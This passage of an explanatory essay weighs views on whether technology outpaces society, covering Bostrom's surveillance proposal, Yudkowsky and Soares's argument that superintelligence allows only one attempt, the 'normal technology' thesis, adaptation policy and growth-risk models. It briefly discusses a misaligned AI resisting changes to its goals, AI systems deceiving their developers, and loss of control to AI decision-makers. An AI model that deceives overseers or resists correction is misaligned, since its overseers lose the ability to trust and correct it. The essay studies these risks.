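Bostrom therefore puts more weight on extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers watch the footage and can send police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Policing would not stop governments from attacking one another, so Type-2a vulnerabilities call for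 an authority that can overrule states. Neither remedy would help much with Type 0, since by definition even well-coordinated people would have gone ahead with the technology.

Bostrom acknowledges the dangers of total surveillance and world government. Total surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. Even before anyone switched it on, a surveillance system would create the risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". A world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured it, no other country would remain to show that people could live differently. Bostrom suggests safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the surveillance system, and does not claim that the benefits outweigh the dangers.

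Bostrom's threshold for devastation weakens the case for world government and total surveillance. A world that had lost 15% of its people could recover, but such a government, if captured, might be the permanent dystopia on Ord's list. Anyone who cares most about irreversible losses should be reluctant to risk that dystopia to prevent a recoverable disaster. The case is stronger if the black ball threatens extinction, a version of the hypothesis that Bostrom defines but mostly sets aside.

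### Why the first failure might be the last

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, treat the creation of a superintelligent AI as the decisive event. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds one with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depends on a division between "before" and "after", set out in a passage that Adler quotes at length in his review. Before, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, so engineers can test their methods, fail and try again. After, it could do both, so whatever keeps it safe must already be in place and must work on the first try, in conditions where nobody has been able to test it.

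Yudkowsky (2026) accepts that people learn as AI improves step by step but doubts that they will learn enough. His paper, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, uses three historical cases to show how a project can allow only one attempt despite years of experience. In one, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update in 1982 to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. In another, a decade later, NASA lost the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve and built up during eleven months without gravity, conditions that no test on Earth could fully reproduce.

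The third case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 based on its experience in the First World War. French commanders expected a German force to need at least three days, and probably a week, to cross the forested Ardennes, which would give them time to bring up troops. In 1940 the Germans crossed faster than that. Their invasion was continuous, with one battalion following another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between battalions.

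Small failures may also be a poor guide to the final one. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence will not destroy a tenth of the planet. An alarming disaster would almost certainly come from an AI weaker than a superintelligence, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, companies might argue that the world urgently needed more powerful AI for defence.

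Critics of the argument mostly accept that some first attempt will be critical. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's post, a commenter quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who objects that this is very different from being unable to learn anything beforehand. Another researcher, Sam Marks, points out that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to study the problem. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that the question is whether people learn enough. The two sides therefore disagree about how well lessons from weak systems carry over to much stronger ones, which the comparison with space probes cannot settle.

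The one-attempt argument shows why a mistake could be so damaging, but not that one is likely. As another commenter observes, Germany also had only one chance to make its Ardennes plan work, and it succeeded. To conclude that death is nearly certain, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that aligning a superintelligence is extremely difficult. A review in Lawfare argues that they haven't proven this, nor established whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity or what would happen before the first superhuman system exists.

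### Being ready for one moment

If the danger comes in one decisive event, the gap between technology and society's capacity to manage it is dangerous mainly because people may be unprepared when that event happens. Average performance is then a poor measure of safety. A regulator could handle 99 out of 100 incidents well and still fail to prevent the one that kills everyone.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compares two speeds in his examples, how quickly something goes off course and how quickly people can correct it. Viking's engineers suddenly lost all ability to correct the lander. The Mars Observer team could have acted, but had no sensor to show that vapour was building up. French commanders misjudged both speeds. This comparison resembles the general idea of technology outpacing society, but it measures the gap at the worst moment instead of over decades.

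Bostrom argues that preparation has to come first because there may be so little warning. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how to use it for mass destruction. Governments would then have days or even hours to respond, but a reliable surveillance system takes years to build and an international agreement can take decades.

Steady improvements in everyday governance, such as faster compensation for injured workers or better privacy law, are therefore worth having but would not stop a decisive event. Success with familiar problems can even mislead people, as the French army's experience of its last war did. But some everyday regulation does address the danger directly. In biotechnology, where a black ball seems most likely, Bostrom recommends background checks for staff in certain laboratories, and would have a few closely monitored companies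 supply synthetic DNA so that fewer people own the machines that make it.

### Where the two views agree and disagree

Gradualists can reply that a decisive event may only be the last step of a long deterioration, and Yudkowsky's own examples support this. The Mars Observer probably exploded in an instant, but the vapours had been accumulating for months. In another part of the supplement, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, he and Soares describe the Titan, a tourist submersible that imploded in 2023 and killed everyone aboard. Repeated dives had gradually pulled apart the layers of its hull. Its sensors had recorded a permanent change in strain the previous year, but nobody at the company treated it as an emergency. Most of the opportunities to prevent the accident came before the final second.

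A defender of the decisive view could answer that a superintelligence would overwhelm even a society in excellent condition. If so, repairing institutions would not help people defeat a superintelligence, but it might still help them avoid facing one, because governments that trust one another are more likely to agree not to build such a system and to believe each other's promises.

The idea of a decisive moment is less useful for gradual disempowerment. Ord's definition implies a point after which people could no longer regain their influence, but if that point passed without any visible incident, nobody could plan around it. The sensible precaution would then be to protect that influence all along.

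The clearest practical conflict is over surveillance. Bostrom sees intensive monitoring as a possible defence against a black ball, whereas Kasirzadeh lists surveillance and the loss of trust it causes among the harms that could bring society down. Priorities also differ. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. A halt could prevent superintelligence, but systems already in use could keep displacing workers and spreading disinformation. Regulators that each watch one industry might catch those problems but lack the power to stop a single reckless developer, so Kasirzadeh wants central controls as well.

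Many other precautions make sense on either view. Better disease surveillance could catch an engineered pandemic early and would also limit the damage from a natural one. Easing hostility between nuclear powers makes a first strike less likely and helps them cooperate when a smaller shock hits a weakened world.

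## The view that society adapts as it goes

People who doubt that technology is dangerously outrunning society often point out that inventions take a long time to change anything, usually citing electricity. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely affected productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised people. They had to work out how to do this by experiment.

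In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict a similar course for AI. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They distinguish four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of that use, which may require companies, customs and laws to change. Benefits and harms come mostly from use, so a sudden advance in a laboratory may have only gradual effects outside it.

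The later stages tend to be slowest where mistakes can cause serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to predict sepsis that doctors were already treating. Self-driving cars improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. The program AlphaZero used a similar loop to reach a superhuman level at chess within hours, because losing a practice game harms no one.

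Even popular products spread less than they appear to. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new feature to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but it can't make them use it. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users access to models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

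If change comes this slowly, regulators have time to act. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries in which companies once competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, meatpacking, mining and aviation, until regulation made them bear the cost. Social media is their exception. Investigators can usually tell whether a car was at fault in a crash, but researchers still disagree about what social media feeds do to people, and regulators have been slow. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that slow regulation would be a problem even if AI spread no faster than it does now, but they think most harms will arrive slowly enough for society to survive it.

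### Does AI still look normal at the end of 2026?

The 2025 essay also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests, because people were already close to the limit of what is possible. Later evidence counts strongly against the claim about persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply, as they did about an earlier experiment, that people often give to charity willingly. The prediction as worded might then still be right, but skilled people were evidently not close to the limit.

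Adoption is harder to judge. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, but this is the kind of figure Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. Better evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. It reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions that month. Its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing each line, so the organisation of the work has changed as well as the tools. But AI can spread more easily in an AI company than almost anywhere else, so Anthropic's experience is weak evidence about adoption in hospitals or courts.

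Both authors have kept the framework but added a condition. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July conference keynote, Narayanan (2026) defended it "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. They had already acknowledged in a footnote to the 2025 guide that the whole thesis might be wrong, and was more likely to be wrong if that happened.

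In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. They had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve.

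AI that improved itself in the laboratory would not automatically remove the obstacles outside it. Drugs discovered by an excellent AI program would still need years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues want people to ask whether trials could be faster. They now write that adapting to AI will take "dramatic institutional change", so they are not claiming that the gap between technology and society's capacity to manage it will close by itself.

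Slow adoption also doesn't protect against people who want to do harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI. For misuse, they argue instead that new tools can help defenders at least as much as attackers. Programs that find software flaws at a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems. Even so, during the transition to the internet, fifteen-year-olds could for a while knock major shopping sites and search engines offline. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

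The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks this view is probably closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035, but that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Slow change gives people time to respond, but their experience may not help them. Gradual disempowerment could also take decades, so slow diffusion is only weak evidence against it.

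### Old law for new machines

Some legal scholars also doubt the pacing problem because, in their view, general law already covers much of what new machines do. Dickinson, one of these scholars, adds that agencies struggle to revise technology-specific rules. Rule-making in the United States has become so slow and legally risky that agencies increasingly issue informal guidance instead. A detailed rule that is hard to change will go out of date sooner than a general one, so some governance lag comes from regulating too specifically.

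The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses divides the complaint that law can't keep up with technology into four problems. A new technology may need special rules, make it unclear how an existing rule applies, make a rule cover too much or too little, or remove the reason for having it. These problems call for different remedies, and a new statute is only one of them. For example, a court can decide whether an email counts as a written contract. Meg Leta Jones, of Georgetown University, objects to the idea that law chases technology. She argues that it wrongly assumes inventions come from outside society, when law also affects which technologies people build and how they use them.

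These are good reasons not to measure danger by counting missing statutes. But general law works best when an identifiable victim can trace the harm to someone who is able to pay. The general law of negligence failed the injured workers Ogburn described for half a century. Courts also mostly act after the damage is done, which doesn't help if a catastrophe leaves nobody to sue.

Not all of these doubts favour doing less. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, the normal-technology essay's argument does not extend to laws against the harms of present-day AI, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

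### Adaptation as a policy

Societies can also plan to adapt. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they have spread. They think governments will need it because developers get harder to control as the cost of developing AI falls. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 model took an estimated $4.6 million or more of computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

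Their framework divides an AI harm into three stages, the use of the system, the first damage and the wider impact, and matches each stage with one kind of measure. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping staff contact details private (avoidance). If the emails arrive anyway, staff training and limits on who can open sensitive files may prevent a break-in (defence). If the criminal still gets in and sells what he finds to a foreign government, false documents that the company planted among the real ones will make the stolen files less useful (remedy).

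Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to larger dangers:

| Danger | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation | Criminalise interference; check that account holders are human | Detect and label AI-made content | Investigate openly; rerun the election in extreme cases |
| Terrorist cyberattack on infrastructure | Cooperate across borders to catch and prosecute attackers | Use AI to find and repair flaws | Keep backup power; practise restarting the grid |
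| Loss of control to AI decision-makers | Restrict automation of high-stakes decisions until systems prove trustworthy | Require human oversight; protect whistleblowers | Remove harmful AI systems from critical roles |

Some of these remedies have precedents. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections. The last remedy, removing an AI system from power, is much less reliable, because a government agency can do it only if the agency doesn't itself depend on such systems.

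To adapt successfully, a society must repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and check whether they work. This can be very slow. Countries took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were well understood. Bernardi and colleagues admit that AI may create problems faster than institutions can deal with them, and that some damage might be permanent if it went unchecked even briefly.

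The time society has to adapt depends on how quickly a dangerous capability spreads. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period when people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI but those groups can't do it yet. She points out that a capability may need a world-class computing cluster at first but run on a gaming chip in a laptop later, often after only a couple of years. Keeping it from terrorists indefinitely would mean policing ever smaller computers. She would rather use the buffer to prepare, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and helping utilities improve their cybersecurity. Better forecasts and modest delays in releasing models openly both lengthen the buffer.

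Suppose experts foresee a new hacking ability eighteen months before criminals get it, and hospitals need twelve months to replace their vulnerable software. The hospitals finish with six months to spare. If AI progress doubles in speed and the warning time shrinks to nine months, hospitals working at the same pace finish three months late.

In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most, and argue that strict controls would therefore gain very little time. But defenders would also have only those few months, unless they had started earlier. Resilience is meant to make up for slow institutions, yet it depends on the same institutions. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay acknowledges that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, and that the US federal government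 is not good at any of these.

Toner does not promise that adaptation will be enough. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she would not "particularly like our chances". She also limits her argument to misuse, because people have long experience with tools that make criminals more powerful but none with machines more capable than themselves.

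### Ozone, HAWK and STOC

The standard example of successful adaptation is the protection of the ozone layer, which has taken decades. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most uses in spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported severe seasonal losses of ozone over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. The protocol at first required only cuts in production, but later amendments required full phase-outs. In a 2022 assessment, the United Nations and its partners expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

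The first treaty came thirteen years after the warning, and full recovery will take about ninety. This response was fast enough because the damage was reversible and grew over decades, industry could develop substitutes, and governments could tighten the rules as they learned more.

A much quicker response came in July 2026. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took sixty hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

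They could do this so quickly because nobody had deployed HAWK. If banks and governments had already built it into their systems, replacing it might have taken years. In this case, people escaped the Collingridge dilemma because they learned about the fault while HAWK was still easy to replace. It also helped that the standards process had other candidates, much as Collingridge would have advised.

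The third case is still in progress. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of 2025 and 2026. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules.

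They therefore limited each author to five papers and ended anonymous submission. STOC's *Call for Papers* also required that every author be human, that papers be public, and that authors disclose substantial use of AI. Each paper needs a video of twenty to thirty minutes in which an author explains it, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Even so, STOC's public list shows 1,665 papers, slightly above the expected range. The organisers describe the rules as experiments and will not announce the accepted papers until February 2027.

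STOC's committee responded quickly, within a single conference cycle, but the problem it faced counts against the claim that AI spreads slowly. Submissions doubled in a year because researchers can use AI to write papers without waiting for their employers to reorganise. The committee and HAWK's designers could also change course without the agreement of rivals or a legislature, which governments can rarely do.

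### Trial and error

Many of these arguments rest on a general faith in trial and error. In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), the American writer Virginia Postrel contrasted "dynamism", a world of constant creation, discovery and competition, with "stasis", in which planners regulate society for the sake of stability. Dynamists doubt that any planner knows enough to choose the right future. They would let people try many things, copy what works and abandon what doesn't. Postrel wants mainly general, lasting rules that people can understand and enforce, and that leave room for groups to make more specific, competing rules within them.

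Toner applies this contrast to AI. She worries that much AI safety thinking leans towards stasis, with few developers and strong central control. Bostrom's proposal for worldwide surveillance is an extreme example. If dynamists are right, such control would remove the experiments and criticism through which a society discovers its mistakes, including mistakes about safety.

David Manheim, who earlier warned about fragile food systems, agrees with a good deal of this. He wants fewer obstacles to building houses, energy supplies and transport, whose effects are fairly predictable. But he objects to treating every new technology the same way. Trial and error works when conditions stay stable long enough for people to use what they have learned. Two traders who expect to meet every week have a reason to be honest, because cheating today would lose them next week's business. If the rules changed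 every week, neither could tell whether being honest would benefit them.

Manheim distinguishes risks with known odds, like the roll of a die, from situations in which people do not know what game they are playing. Over the centuries, new weapons repeatedly shifted the advantage between attack and defence, and states adjusted because each shift took decades or longer. But before the First World War, deadlier weapons and a fragile system of alliances left governments with little idea of what they were starting. Manheim wants societies to look for kinds of progress that bring large benefits with less instability, rather than adopt a medium speed for everything.

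How fast a technology changes affects whether society can adapt as it goes. Suppose a regulator needs five years of accident reports to write a good rule. If the product changes every fifteen years, each rule fits the current product for ten years. If it changes every four years, even a competent regulator's rules will always describe a product that is no longer on sale.

Dynamists can answer that learning speeds up too. A billion users can find a common fault in a product within hours, and AI can help to analyse their reports. This works for faults that appear quickly, but researchers cannot learn in one year how ten years with an AI companion would affect a child, however many users there are.

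## The view that faster progress is safer

A regulator who needs five years of accident reports would presumably welcome slower progress, but whether it would make society safer depends on how dangerous those five years are. The world already has nuclear arsenals and can engineer pathogens, so people who take more time to learn are also exposed to these dangers for longer.

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2025) make an economic case for faster progress in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Most earlier economic work compared growth with a perfectly safe standstill. If any risky technology already exists, they argue, further development can also lower the danger, because it brings technical remedies sooner and makes societies rich enough to pay for safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate,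 faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

### Crossing a dangerous range quickly

The simplest form of the argument considers only state risk. An earlier version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes this argument using a model in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. "Technology" here includes everything that affects the danger, including vaccines and disease surveillance as well as the ability to make pathogens.

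Suppose, using invented figures, that society must cross a range of technology levels where the hazard rate for catastrophe is 1% a year, and that it is safe on the other side. At the present pace the crossing takes forty years. Cumulative risk is 0.01 × 40 = 0.4, and the chance of survival is exp(−0.4), or about 67%. At twice the pace the crossing takes twenty years, cumulative risk falls to 0.2, and the chance of survival rises to about 82%. The technologies are just as dangerous, but people spend half as long at each dangerous level. If society stopped inside the range and stayed there, catastrophe would eventually be certain.

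The same reasoning works for any pattern of danger:

cumulative risk = the sum, over all technology levels, of (hazard rate at that level × time spent there)

Acceleration shortens the crossing without changing the yearly hazard at each stage. This can be hard for people living through it to see. If the hazard were 0.5% a year for the first half of the crossing and 1.5% for the second, the total would still be 0.4 at the present pace and 0.2 at double speed. But at double speed the yearly hazard would triple after ten years instead of twenty, and people living then might reasonably blame the acceleration.

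Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine the opposite case, in which a disaster returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk of catastrophe may well have been lower then. But humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation of the past century again, and if that century were repeated enough times, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

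If no safe region lies ahead, catastrophe eventually comes at any ordinary speed of progress, so a temporary acceleration cannot make it more likely. It could bring catastrophe sooner, which matters a good deal to everyone who would have lived in the meantime. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make long-term survival possible. Suppose the hazard rate is 1/A, where A is the level of technology. If A grows in proportion to time, the hazard falls too slowly, cumulative hazard grows without limit, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero. If A grows as the square of time, starting from 1, cumulative hazard over all time is 1, which gives a 37% chance of survival.

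This version gives no reason why advanced technology should be safe. Someone who thinks inventions have mostly raised the hazard so far would be supporting acceleration in what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the "blind hope" that the trend reverses. The result also applies only if everything speeds up together. A programme that brought forward pathogen engineering but not vaccines would send society along a different path, possibly a worse one.

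### Why a richer society might buy more safety

The environmental Kuznets curve describes pollution that rises while a poor country industrialises and falls once its richer citizens want clean air. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think existential risk may follow the same path, because people will give up more for safety as they get richer. A poor society gains a lot from each dangerous invention and has little to spare, but as it grows richer, it gains less from further consumption and has more to lose.

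In their model, a planner decides each year what share x of society's potential output people will consume. The rest goes on safety, either directly, as in pandemic detection, or through output that society gives up by banning risky processes. The hazard rate is

hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

where α measures how strongly technology raises the danger and β how strongly sacrifices reduce it. In their numerical example α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the level of technology then doubles the hazard, while halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology and kept its consumption unchanged, by spending all the gains on safety, would therefore halve its hazard rate. The model needs β to be larger than α. Otherwise no society could make itself safer without consuming less and less.

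At first the planner spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Later the planner spends a growing share of output on it. Whether the hazard then falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number γ. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If γ is 1.5, as in the example, it is worth about 35% as much. When γ is 1 or below, catastrophe is certain even under the planner's best policy, because extra consumption stays too valuable for the planner to give up enough of it for safety.

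The example starts in 1949 and reaches the present in year 75, when the hazard rate is 0.1% a year. The hazard peaks around year 100 and then declines slowly, by about 0.4% of its value each year in the long run. The chance of survival from the present onward is about 65%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the inputs to make the curve easy to see, so this figure is not a forecast.

They then consider a sudden ten-year leap in technology. Society would skip ten years of risk, but its chance of survival would rise by only about 0.7 percentage points. With the same figures, lowering the hazard rate by a tenth throughout would raise the chance of survival to about 68%, an improvement four times as large. A lasting acceleration has another benefit in the model, because people who expect a more valuable future will spend more today to protect it.

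It is unclear how well this describes real governments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. They think this greatly understates what the world sacrifices for safety, because it omits regulation and precautions against smaller disasters. They also point out that three centuries ago nobody spent anything on preventing man-made extinction, since the idea barely existed. The rise in spending since then fits the curve, but it would also fit a world in which safety spending grew much too slowly.

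Carl Shulman, an existential risk researcher, raised a more basic objection in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft. He argued that if governments had solved their coordination problems and understood the trade-offs, they could already have very low risk and high consumption. If they haven't, they can still build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they become. For example, two rival states might each want safety more as they grew wealthier but still spend the extra wealth on weapons.

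### When safety keeps its own timetable

Trammell and Aschenbrenner provide their own counterexample, which is close to a mathematical statement of progress outrunning society's capacity to manage it. The hazard rate is A times x, where A is technology's power and x now stands for society's remaining lack of protection. Technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k, where a larger k means faster growth, while x falls as (1 + t)^−2 whatever happens to technology. If management capacity is the inverse of x, the hazard rate is technology's power divided by that capacity.

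Multiplying A by x gives a hazard rate of (1 + t)^(k−2). For k below 1, adding this up over all future time gives

cumulative risk = 1/(1 − k)

The time unit is arbitrary. If it is a century, the hazard rate starts at 1 per century, or roughly 1% a year, and the results are as follows.

| k | Hazard rate after nine centuries | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no growth) | 0.01 per century | 1 | 37% |
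| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 | 0.10 | unlimited | zero |

The danger falls steadily in every row. With k = 1, it drops by 90% in nine centuries, and each generation is safer than the last. But the chance of surviving those nine centuries is only 10%. The chance of survival falls to 1% after ninety-nine centuries and keeps shrinking towards zero. Capacity grows faster than technology in this case too, but not fast enough to prevent this. If the two grew at the same rate (k = 2), the danger would not fall.

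In the earlier model, faster technological progress brought the safe future closer. Acceleration is harmful in the counterexample because when safety arrives doesn't depend on the pace of technology, so faster progress only gives people more powerful technology while they wait.

### When speed itself adds to the danger

Transition risk is the risk that comes from introducing a technology. How speed affects this risk depends on how the danger of each experiment varies with the number of experiments going on at once.

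The economist Charles Jones has modelled risky invention as Russian roulette. In his model, each new technology carries the same chance of disaster however quickly the next one follows, so faster progress brings the dangers sooner but does not add to them. The only way to reduce the risk is to stop before reaching the dangerous technologies. A faster pace would raise the total risk, however, if ten experiments in one year were more dangerous than the same ten spread over a decade, perhaps because the same few inspectors had to supervise them all.

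In a passage that Web Smith quotes in *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that such steeply rising danger limits the best growth rate, but add that this rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. To see why, suppose the forty-year crossing, with its state risk of 1% a year, also carries a transition risk that is 0.25% a year at the present pace and quadruples whenever the pace doubles.

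| Pace | Years to cross | State risk | Transition risk | Total | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 80 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 43% |
| Present | 40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 61% |
| Double | 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 67% |
| Four times | 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 61% |
| Eight times | 5 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 43% |

In this example, doubling the present pace is best, and eight times the present pace is as dangerous as half the present pace. But if the transition risk at the present pace were 4% a year instead of 0.25%, the best pace would be half the present one, so growth would still be positive but much slower than today's.

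Smith overlooks this when he tells executives that risk is "outrun" and that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely. If there is some state risk and progress eventually leads to safety, the mathematics shows that a permanent standstill is not the safest course. It does not show whether the world is moving too slowly or too fast, because that depends on hazard rates that nobody has measured.

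Good policy can make a fast pace safer. A system that monitors wastewater for new diseases protects against every biological experiment under way, so the same spending covers ten experiments as well as one. In the 2024 model, with such shared protection, acceleration can reduce risk even where it would otherwise increase it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their equations exaggerate the effect, because each laboratory also needs its own safety equipment and trained staff.

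### Bostrom's case for launching superintelligence soon

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies similar reasoning to a single technology. He considers how many years of life people who already exist can expect, rather than whether civilisation survives, which is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's concern. About 170,000 of these people die every day, and he hopes a superintelligence would cure disease and reverse ageing. He therefore compares launching one to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

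The calculation starts with an average of 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence. With it, Bostrom assumes, everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If p is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching immediately is better than never launching whenever

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

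or when p is below about 97%. At that threshold, people accept thirty-four chances in thirty-five of immediate death for one chance of a very long life, and the average comes out the same as before. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only twenty years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Few people face a choice between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom next allows for waiting while researchers make the launch safer. But in his model each person has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in any year before the launch. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a year's delay raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%. That is a relative gain of 2.5%, which roughly cancels the chance of dying during the delay. If the risk starts at 50%, the same rate of progress raises the chance of success from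 50% to 55%, and waiting is clearly worthwhile.

These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, before any discounting of the future:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
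| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays make sense when safety progress is moderate, because waiting is pointless if progress is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. By Bostrom's formula, if risk falls by a tenth each year, people should stop waiting once it is down to about 19%, which means that even a launch at the best time would have that chance of killing everyone.

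Some results change drastically with the assumptions. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch at once. If people also value each future year 3% less than the one before it, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If, in addition, life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the best choice is again to launch at once. The results vary much less when safety improves quickly. If the same initial risk halves each year, the best delay is between three and four years in all three cases.

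Bostrom's more detailed model separates the time spent developing the system from any pause before it is widely deployed. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system and use it in their work. In one scenario, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. A pause in the early months therefore reduces risk far more than an equally long pause before the system is finished. With an initial risk of 20%, the best pause in this scenario is about 1.3 years. Bostrom calls the strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then be ready to slow down before using it at scale.

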